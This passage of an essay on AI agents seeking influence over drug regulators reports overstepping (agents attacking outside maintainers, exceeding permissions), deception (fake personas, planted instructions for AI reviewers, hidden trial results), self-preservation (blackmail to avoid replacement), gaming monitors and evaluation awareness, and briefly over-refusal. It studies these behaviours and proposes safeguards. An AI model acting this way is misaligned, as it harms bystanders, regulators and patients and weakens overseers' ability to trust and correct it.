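It does less well on completeness. All seven of its profiles of people and companies using AI are success stories. One is about Valius, which analysed 15 clients' tumours and found possible treatments for all of them, but the profile leaves out how many got better. The requests also fit OpenAI's products better than they fit its diagnosis. If trials are the bottleneck, one would expect trial capacity to come first, but it is listed with energy, chips and factories.

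None of this makes the paper manipulative, because officials can see who wrote it and discount it accordingly. They couldn't do that if the same requests arrived as 500 letters from apparently unconnected patients.

### True arguments that drown out other people

An agent could follow every rule about honesty and still do damage by producing too much. At a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, described a hypothetical small town that receives 30,000 automated comments and has 48 hours to find the three or four from real residents. Staff would have to read more than ten comments a minute around the clock.

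The simplest reply is that agencies should weigh arguments instead of counting comments, so that 20,000 versions of one argument count once. But someone still has to find the repeats, and differently worded comments are harder to group than form letters. An AI tool could group them, but it might discard an unusual comment from a patient along with the copies.

Sometimes a regulator wants to know how many people hold a view, such as how many patients would accept a dangerous side effect in return for a longer life. It could then survey a random sample. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, and sending more letters would not change the result.

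A single long document can also burden reviewers. If an agent filed one signed petition with 400 accurate objections to a rival's drug, reviewers might spend weeks answering them while other patients waited. Page limits for each organisation would help if they also covered its subsidiaries and the groups it funds.

Banning AI assistance would be a mistake because it would most hurt people without lawyers. The British service Objector uses AI to write objections to building plans. It makes objecting easier, which appeals to residents but alarms planners. The couple who designed it had spent hundreds of hours trying to understand the planning system. A family affected by a rare disease could use similar help to respond to an FDA proposal. California's standard of ordinary human volume seems about right for individuals, though officials will find it hard to check when people can comment anonymously.

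### When openness costs lives

The other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, but the FDA would want another year-long trial if it saw one ambiguous result. The agent correctly believes the trial is unnecessary. If it reports the result instead of hiding it, 5,000 more people will die.

One reply is that other agents will be just as confident but wrong. Once reviewers learned that agents hid results whenever they felt sure, they would have to check every submission more thoroughly. If that added two months to each of the 46 novel drugs the FDA's drug centre approved in 2025, the combined delay would be 92 months, compared with the 12 saved by the deception. This comparison leaves out how many patients need each drug, so a sufficiently important drug could change the result. But an agent that hid results on those grounds would need to be right about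 the drug, its importance and the chance of escaping notice, and its training may have biased all three judgments in the sponsor's favour.

An agent that advocates openly also has more options than the objection implies. It can ask its sponsor to publish the full data, to request a public hearing, or to offer the drug to dying patients while the trial runs. Replimune won approval for its melanoma treatment soon after outside experts discussed the evidence in public.

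Honest advocacy will sometimes fail, and patients will die because an agent told the truth to an institution that was wrong. People in that position have sometimes broken the law openly and accepted the punishment, which lets others judge whether they were right. An agent that hides a trial result gives nobody that chance, and it can't be punished in any ordinary sense. An agent could instead refuse to keep working on the application or tell its sponsor that it thinks the FDA is making a mistake, though neither would get the drug to patients that year.

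## What do AI agents do when a person or institution blocks their task?

The best evidence so far comes from public software projects, where volunteers called maintainers decide which changes to accept. Their role is a little like a drug regulator's, and both can refuse an AI agent's submission.

### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well models could break into simulated computer networks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, found no permitted way in and turned to a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent submitted malicious code to the project, then invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept it.

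When someone examined the code and warned that it was malicious, the agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the agent passed the problem off as an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never approved the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. Even if the code had been harmless, the agent's messages would have failed the disclosure and truth requirements of the test for legitimate advocacy.

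AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. According to XenoSpectrum, in five of the eight less serious runs the agent expected an AI system to review its work and tried to plant instructions for that system, much as some scientists have done in their papers.

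The conditions made this more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some of its instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. But AISI reports that agents took unsanctioned actions even in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

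### The same attack with more evidence

During the attack, the agent had described the maintainer as a "persona" in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They restarted the task from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, and used another AI system to simulate the internet so that the replays could not hurt anyone.

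An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary, because it can only process a limited amount of text at once. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the agent continue, and separately asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

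After about four of the additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but even after all 16, it attacked in every replay. A direct order worked much better, though not every time. When the summary also contained a section that said not to attack, the agent attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

These results make a model's good answers less reassuring, including GPT-4o's refusal when Thorstad asked it about giving everyone tumours. Mythos 5 gave good answers too. Five of the other six models in the replays also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5.

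The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning". For example, it found a file of instructions for AI coding tools in the project and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent, though a human who used such tools would have had the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this one, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

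A drug company's agent would have many chances to reason this way. When a patient in a trial falls ill, someone has to judge whether the drug caused it. An agent that needed a clean safety record could find a reason to blame something else each time, and each judgment might look defensible on its own.

### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

Järviniemi and colleagues then generated 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

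| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Harm or limits of the task |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Harm or limits of the task |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Harm or limits of the task |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Harm or limits of the task |
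| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Harm or limits of the task |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked too difficult. OpenAI's next two models were more capable and attacked more often. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers. Astra's 32 percent attack rate is hard to interpret, though, because in 89 percent of its runs it wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have treated the whole exercise as a game.

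Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mentions of a possible alignment test appeared in only 2 percent of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in those of the newer Claude models.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly affect its behavior. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways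 to prevent the replacement.

Anthropic's more recent models seem more alert to tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43 percent of the company's behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, readings of the model's internal states suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting little about whether the suspicion makes the model behave better or worse. A drug company using such a model would need to know, because its agent would mostly work on real applications.

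### Outside the hacking tests

AISI had asked all its agents to break into a network, so attacking a bystander was a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an agent drafting a drug application.

In a case from ordinary use in February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human behind each contribution. By his account, the agent then researched his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. The agent's anonymous owner later said they hadn't asked for the post, but they had given the agent standing instructions not to back down when it was right. Outsiders can't check how much the owner steered it. If the story is accurate, the agent put public pressure on Shambaugh in roughly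 the way a press campaign puts pressure on an official who refuses to approve a drug.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that agents probed its website and impersonated its staff in October 2026, during another company's alignment test. The agents did not reach any private data.

Serious incidents still seem rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million of the company's transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. The search found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during hacking tests, and no other incidents as severe. It began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that left an awkward result out of a report.

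Experiments set in medicine appear to be scarce, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that their results come only from hacking challenges. The closest evidence may be a set of 40 simulated workplace tasks built by Miles Li and colleagues (2025), in which an agent must meet a performance target and can do it by breaking a safety, legal or ethical rule. The twelve models tested broke the rules in 1.3 to 71.4 percent of cases, with nine of them between 30 and 50 percent. These tasks resemble a drug company's work more than hacking does, but they don't show how an agent would treat a regulator that kept asking for another trial.

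### How well AI persuades

The invented people in AISI's incident failed to persuade the maintainer, but AI has done far better in experiments where it only had to talk. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Drug reviewers are harder to persuade than the people in these experiments, because they have the trial data and colleagues who will argue back. Patients are a closer match, since a nurse inviting someone to join a trial is similar to a canvasser asking for a donation. If AI is that much better at persuading people to say yes, ethics boards will have to check more carefully that patients understand what they are agreeing to.

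### From one volunteer to a regulator

A maintainer may be one person working in the evenings, while the FDA has thousands of staff, keeps records for decades, can demand a sponsor's raw data and can refer people who lie to it to prosecutors. It would be hard to pass off an invented expert in a meeting with an FDA review team.

American drug approval also goes through a single agency, the FDA, so an agent has nowhere else to apply if it is refused. An agent that a software maintainer turns away can try other projects. With a 2 percent chance of success at each of 50 projects, it would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). In medicine, an agent could still try more than one ethics board, hospital or insurer, and one board doesn't always know what another has refused.

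Regulators also accept information from the public. Anyone can report a side effect to the FDA, so an agent could file false reports of patients harmed by a rival's drug. FDA staff treat such reports as leads rather than proof, but they would still have to spend time checking them.

Courts may deter a drug company much more than they deter its agent. The earlier calculation about hiding a side effect assumed an optimizer that weighed its chance of getting caught. Mythos 5 kept going after someone had publicly exposed its code. An agent like that might try to deceive the FDA even when the expected penalty outweighed the expected gain. The sponsor would face that penalty, so it has a strong reason to watch what its agent sends.

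Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this year's incidents had different causes but all lacked monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. A sponsor could have a person or another AI system read every message before the agent sends it. Motivated reasoning makes this review less reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify it. A sponsor's monitor should check the agent's claims against the trial data and give little weight to its explanations.

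Human checks worked in July. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the maintainer refused to approve it. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An agency as short-staffed as the FDA can't count on that vigilance.

### Why the agents did it

The most likely explanation is that training taught these models to finish tasks but only partly taught them what they may not do along the way. This would explain why the models' bad arguments always favoured carrying on, and why Mythos 5 tended to give up mainly when it ran into practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues lean towards this view but call their evidence indirect, because they don't know how the companies trained the models. They add that Anthropic investigated similar incidents of its own and also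 found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated.

The test setting partly explains Mythos 5's behavior. Hacking challenges reward sneaky solutions, and real ones often contain simulated people, so its first guess that the maintainer was simulated wasn't absurd. That guess became much harder to excuse after 16 pieces of evidence to the contrary. MJ Rathbun wasn't in a test, though its instructions probably made it more combative.

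There is little sign that AI agents want influence beyond what helps with their current task. The closest example is an agent in AISI's test that left public messages offering to work with other agents and telling them how to reuse its accounts, which later agents did. This looks like the resource accumulation Omohundro predicted. But the agents used the accounts on the same challenge, and nothing suggests that any of them wanted influence over the maintainer for another purpose.

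Whether an agent seeks only to finish its task or seeks influence in general matters less when a regulator blocks the task. An agent that had only learned to finish its task would still have a reason to pressure the FDA until the agency approved the drug. That reason should disappear after approval, whereas an agent that sought influence in general would keep cultivating officials.

Researchers could test for this in a simulated drug programme where every agent has the same opportunities to win over officials. The simulated regulator could approve half of the drugs at once and demand another trial for the rest, and the researchers could count how many agents in each group took those opportunities. They should also vary whether a better analysis of the data would change the regulator's mind, because an agent that deceives people when honesty would have worked is more worrying than one that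 does so only after every honest argument fails.

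## Which goals and limits would weaken the reason to seek influence?

An AI agent's reason to seek influence depends heavily on the task people give it. A company developing a cancer drug could set any of these four:

| Task | Whose decisions would the agent gain from changing? | When does more influence stop helping? |
|---|---|---|
| End cancer deaths as fast as possible | Funders, ethics boards, regulators, insurers, hospitals and legislators | When nobody dies of cancer |
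| Get this drug approved | FDA reviewers, their advisers and anyone who can put pressure on them | When the FDA approves the drug |
| Design a molecule that binds this target | Whoever tests the molecule | When a test confirms that it binds strongly enough |
| Write an accurate application for a person to submit | Employees who hold the data, and whoever judges the draft | When that person accepts the draft |

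Ending cancer deaths as fast as possible is an open-ended goal, so more influence nearly always helps, including influence outside medicine. Smoking causes roughly three in ten American cancer deaths, which gives the agent a reason to sway legislators on tobacco taxes. In Russell's cancer case, nearly 25,000 people die each day, so an agent that cared only about this goal would want influence over any official who could save it a day.

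An agent asked to get a drug approved has reason to seek influence mainly over the FDA, and it is rewarded for approval even if the drug is useless. Influence stops helping once the FDA approves the drug, unless the company also asks the agent to keep the drug on the market.

Even a narrow task leaves an agent some reason to influence whoever scores its work. Influence barely helps with designing a molecule, because no official can change how tightly it binds, but an agent could gain by persuading the chemist who measures the binding to repeat a disappointing test until it gave a better result. Similarly, if the agent's score on the application task depends on whether a manager likes the draft, the draft only has to look accurate. The company could remove most of this reason to seek influence by having someone the agent can't contact check the work against the raw data.

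### An end point, a deadline and a handover

A bounded goal limits how much influence can add. If an agent has a chance *p* of finishing its task honestly, influence can raise that chance by at most 1 − *p*. If the task fails whenever anyone discovers a deception, an agent that is 97 percent sure of finishing honestly should reject any deception with more than a 3 percent risk of discovery. A goal of going as fast as possible has no such ceiling, since there may always be a faster plan.

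A goal with an end point weakens the reason to seek influence only if the agent can tell when it has reached that point. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking, and more resources would always help it check. A deadline avoids this problem because an agent that must deliver its best draft by 1 March has no use for more resources after that date.

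*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that AI agents with many different goals would see people's power to overrule them as a disadvantage. It concedes that an agent might never see it that way if it stops once it reaches a threshold or plans over too short a period. The paper warns that an agent that does may leave this power in place but make people less willing to use it, for instance by making itself indispensable.

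The ceiling on what influence can add doesn't weaken the reason to seek it when someone blocks the honest route, because *p* then falls to zero and any trick looks better than failure. The company can change this by giving the agent credit for handing the problem to a person. Suppose it scores a finished task as 1, an honest handover as 0.8 and a discovered deception as 0. A blocked agent then has reason to deceive people only if it is more than 80 percent sure of getting away with it. Raising the credit to 1 would remove that reason, but the agent would then hand over every task it had any doubt about.

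When a decision belongs to an institution, the agent's task should end when it hands over its work. For example, the agent writes an ethics application, a person takes it to the board, and the agent's score doesn't depend on whether the board approves it. If the board asks for another study, the person decides whether to give the agent a new task.

### Bans on certain means

A company could also forbid its agent to contact officials. But an agent with the approval task might then write to patient groups, which would contact the officials instead. A short list of permitted actions is harder to get around than a list of forbidden ones, and it works best if the software enforces it, for example by not giving the agent an email account.

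*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world to be dangerous in the ways the paper describes. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. A drug company could use one to predict side effects. Its predictions would still affect what people decide, as Elsa's summaries do at the FDA, but the AI would have no reason to prefer one decision to another.

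Jessica Taylor proposed a subtler limit in 2016, called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions people might take by how well they would serve the goal, then picks at random from, say, the top 1 percent. This makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it is among people. If one in 100,000 plans by human employees involves bribing an official, the quantilizer would choose bribery at most once in 1,000 plans. But the limit doesn't prevent common misconduct. If one human briefing in ten leaves out an awkward result, the quantilizer could leave one out every time, because that is only a tenfold increase.

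### Reward for good evidence

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a way of training AI that would suit an agent designing clinical trials. They had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program itself. When they rewarded it for passing its own tests, it learned to write easy ones. It stopped when they scored the tests on their quality, regardless of whether the program later passed them. A sponsor could likewise score a trial design before the results arrive, so the agent would gain nothing from a design that made the drug look better than it was.

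The sponsor could also ask the agent to forecast each trial's result and penalize it by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose the agent thinks a drug has a 30 percent chance of success. If it says so, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it claims 80 percent to please the company, the expected penalty rises to 0.46. The agent could still improve its score by making the result match its forecast, so it should have no part in running the trial.

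### Do agents keep to their bounds?

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that was not permitted. In one task, an agent had to draft a follow-up email from a contact record, but it could also search a manager's mailbox for material. The most capable models, from Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen families, exceeded their permissions in 43 to 61 percent of runs. This was rarely necessary, since at least one run succeeded within its permissions in 86 percent of the tasks examined.

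In about a fifth of Cao and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept working after it should have stopped, so telling an agent when to stop isn't enough. A company that sets a deadline should also shut the agent down at that time. The study's figures don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that had already tempted trial agents.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents behave when there is no permitted way to succeed. In one of its 30 hacking tasks, the agent needed a code from a help-desk ticket it wasn't allowed to read, and could get it only by reassigning the ticket to itself, which its instructions ruled out. Across such tasks, the eight models kept to their instructions in 34 to 87 percent of runs. They would probably do so more often if they had an honest way to succeed, but a drug company's agent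 would be in a similar position whenever the FDA refused its application.

Checking only whether the agent succeeded would have missed many of the violations. In 4 to 32 percent of cases, an agent's success proved that it had broken the rules. A second check of everything the agents did found violations in 13 to 66 percent of cases, because many agents broke the rules and still failed. A sponsor that investigated only suspicious approvals would likewise miss an agent that tried and failed to pressure a reviewer.

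The two tests gave conflicting results on whether more capable models are harder to restrain. Cao and colleagues found that models which completed more tasks also overstepped more, but the most obedient model, Llama 4 Maverick, finished only 27 percent of its tasks and so had few chances to overstep. In ScopeBench, Claude Opus 4.8 was more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and 36 percentage points more obedient. Training seems to matter more than capability, which is consistent with the sharp improvement in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5.

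Asking for permission also helps. In an experiment described in *DelegationBench* (2026), four models acted without authorisation in 10.5 to 26.6 percent of runs, and less often when they asked the user first. They overstepped more under ordinary pressure to finish than when someone had planted malicious instructions. Other research it cites found the opposite fault, with models refusing permitted work because it looked risky.

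### Splitting a cure into parts

Carlsmith's conditions for an AI going rogue suggest dividing a long project into short tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued more broadly that people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from many separate services, without building one agent that pursues large goals of its own.

To develop a cancer drug, separate systems could propose targets, design molecules, draft the trial plan, read scans and write the application. Each would hand its work to a person and stop. None would need the FDA's approval to finish its task, so none would gain from influencing the agency.

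But the proposal is most open to attack at the point where somebody has to combine the parts. A molecule, a trial plan and an application don't cure anyone until an ethics board, a regulator and an insurer have agreed. Whoever turns them into a treatment faces all the institutional limits that a single medical optimizer would, and so has the same reason to seek influence.

Splitting the work among AI systems may even hide the problem if an AI coordinator combines the results. One system could list how each FDA adviser has voted, another could summarise which side effects each adviser worries about, and a third could write letters from patients. Each task looks harmless, and only the coordinator would have information about its purpose, so a system that would refuse to run a pressure campaign might do any of them.

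If the work on a cure is split up and a company joins the parts, the reason to seek influence is as strong as before. Biogen, for example, didn't need an AI to press for the approval of aducanumab. But splitting the work can leave that reason with people who have something to lose. The public knows who the company is, courts can punish it in ways they can't punish software, and institutions have decades of practice in dealing with companies that want something from them.

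I think this reply is right as long as people actually join the parts themselves. A manager who approves whatever an AI coordinator proposes isn't doing that. Competition pushes companies towards this arrangement, because a coordinator that never waits for a manager will finish sooner. The person in charge should therefore have to explain what each task is for and how the results fit together, as well as sign off on the results.

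### Authority in stages in Utah

Utah is testing how far an identifiable company and a named doctor can keep AI accountable. The state's AI office can work with the agency that regulates a profession to temporarily waive a state rule for one company.

In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health use AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from a list of approved topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives different terms, under which two physicians approve every prescription at first and monthly reviews sample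 at least 10 percent in the final stage.

These stages are good at catching common mistakes but can miss rare ones. If the AI harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 55 percent chance that none of the first 600 came to harm (0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55), in which case the company would move to samples without anyone noticing the problem. A 10 percent sample would probably miss a single bad prescription, but if there were 20, it would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one.

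Staged authority therefore suits an AI that makes thousands of small, similar decisions. It would work much less well for approving drugs, where each decision is different and one mistake can affect a million people. A sponsor could still use staged authority for smaller jobs within a drug programme, such as judging whether the drug caused a trial patient's illness.

Utah also requires the AI to stop and hand the case over to a person if, for example, a condition is getting worse, and the state says it writes its agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". In early data from an older pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed 28 percent to a physician, according to TechTarget. But from January to September the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests, according to Nonalgorithmic's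 *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Handovers at the early rate would explain only some of the uncompleted requests, so some patients may have given up.

Utah says patients know whom to hold responsible, because every prescription carries a licensed physician's name and the company must insure itself against malpractice claims. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, whose argument Nonalgorithmic summarises, are less sure, because they found that responsibility for Doctronic's renewals was spread over the developer, a physician who had reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient. In its terms of service, Doctronic capped damages and denied that patients had a doctor–patient relationship with the service. Utah says its agreements forbid companies to disclaim liability broadly, but a patient who wanted to sue would still have to argue about those terms. Doctronic's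 executives wouldn't tell a reporter whether the company had sought the FDA's permission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They said nobody had consulted them beforehand, Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every refill, and let the pilot continue. The state has since tightened the terms. Doctronic originally needed 250 reviewed prescriptions in total before its AI could act alone, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines. The board also has a working group that comments on new proposals.

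The company Doctronic wanted the rule set aside, and state officials agreed. No AI system pushed for this. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic is now in talks with Arizona and Wyoming. Michelle Mello, a law professor there, warns that after a state allows one use, "pretty quickly, we end up admitting a much larger presence of AI". So even a narrow AI system can gain authority because a company seeks it for the system. However, the licensing board knew whom to write to, and Utah can end the agreement at any time.

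### What restraint costs

If a drug programme needed 40 handovers and people took three days to answer each, the waiting would add 120 days. Pancreatic cancer kills about 50,000 Americans a year, so a four-month delay to a complete cure could lead to up to 17,000 deaths. A company could cut the delay to 40 days by hiring enough people to answer within a day, and many handovers could happen while other work continued.

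The larger drawback is that a restrained AI can't force anyone to remove the delays that institutions cause, such as duplicate ethics reviews. The AI could write a clear case for changing the rules, but people would have to act on it.

A few officials can remove delays quickly when they have the authority and want to act, as British regulators did for the RECOVERY trial. Reform is much slower when several bodies must share the cost or give something up, as with the 12-year effort over bone density and the stalled hepatitis C bill. Restraint has its greatest downside in these slower cases, where an optimizer with more influence might have saved years.

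Utah's pilots offer a middle course, since their main purpose is to find out whether a rule should change. The AI office can't rewrite the rule itself, but it reports to the legislature each year. A pilot can last at most three years, including extensions, which is slow for a dying patient but much faster than 12 years. However, about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had put safety first and left most measures of benefit for later. A legislature deciding on those results would know more about the risks of the exception to the old rule than about its benefits to patients.

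Governments could also use AI to speed up reform without giving the AI any authority. A health department could ask an AI for an accurate public list of the rules that delay treatment most, with the evidence for each and the harm each rule prevents. The task would end on a fixed date, and the AI's score would depend on whether outside experts could confirm its figures. Officials would have to accept or reject each proposal within, say, 90 days and publish their reasons. This deadline would keep proposals from going unanswered for years, though officials could still make bad decisions.
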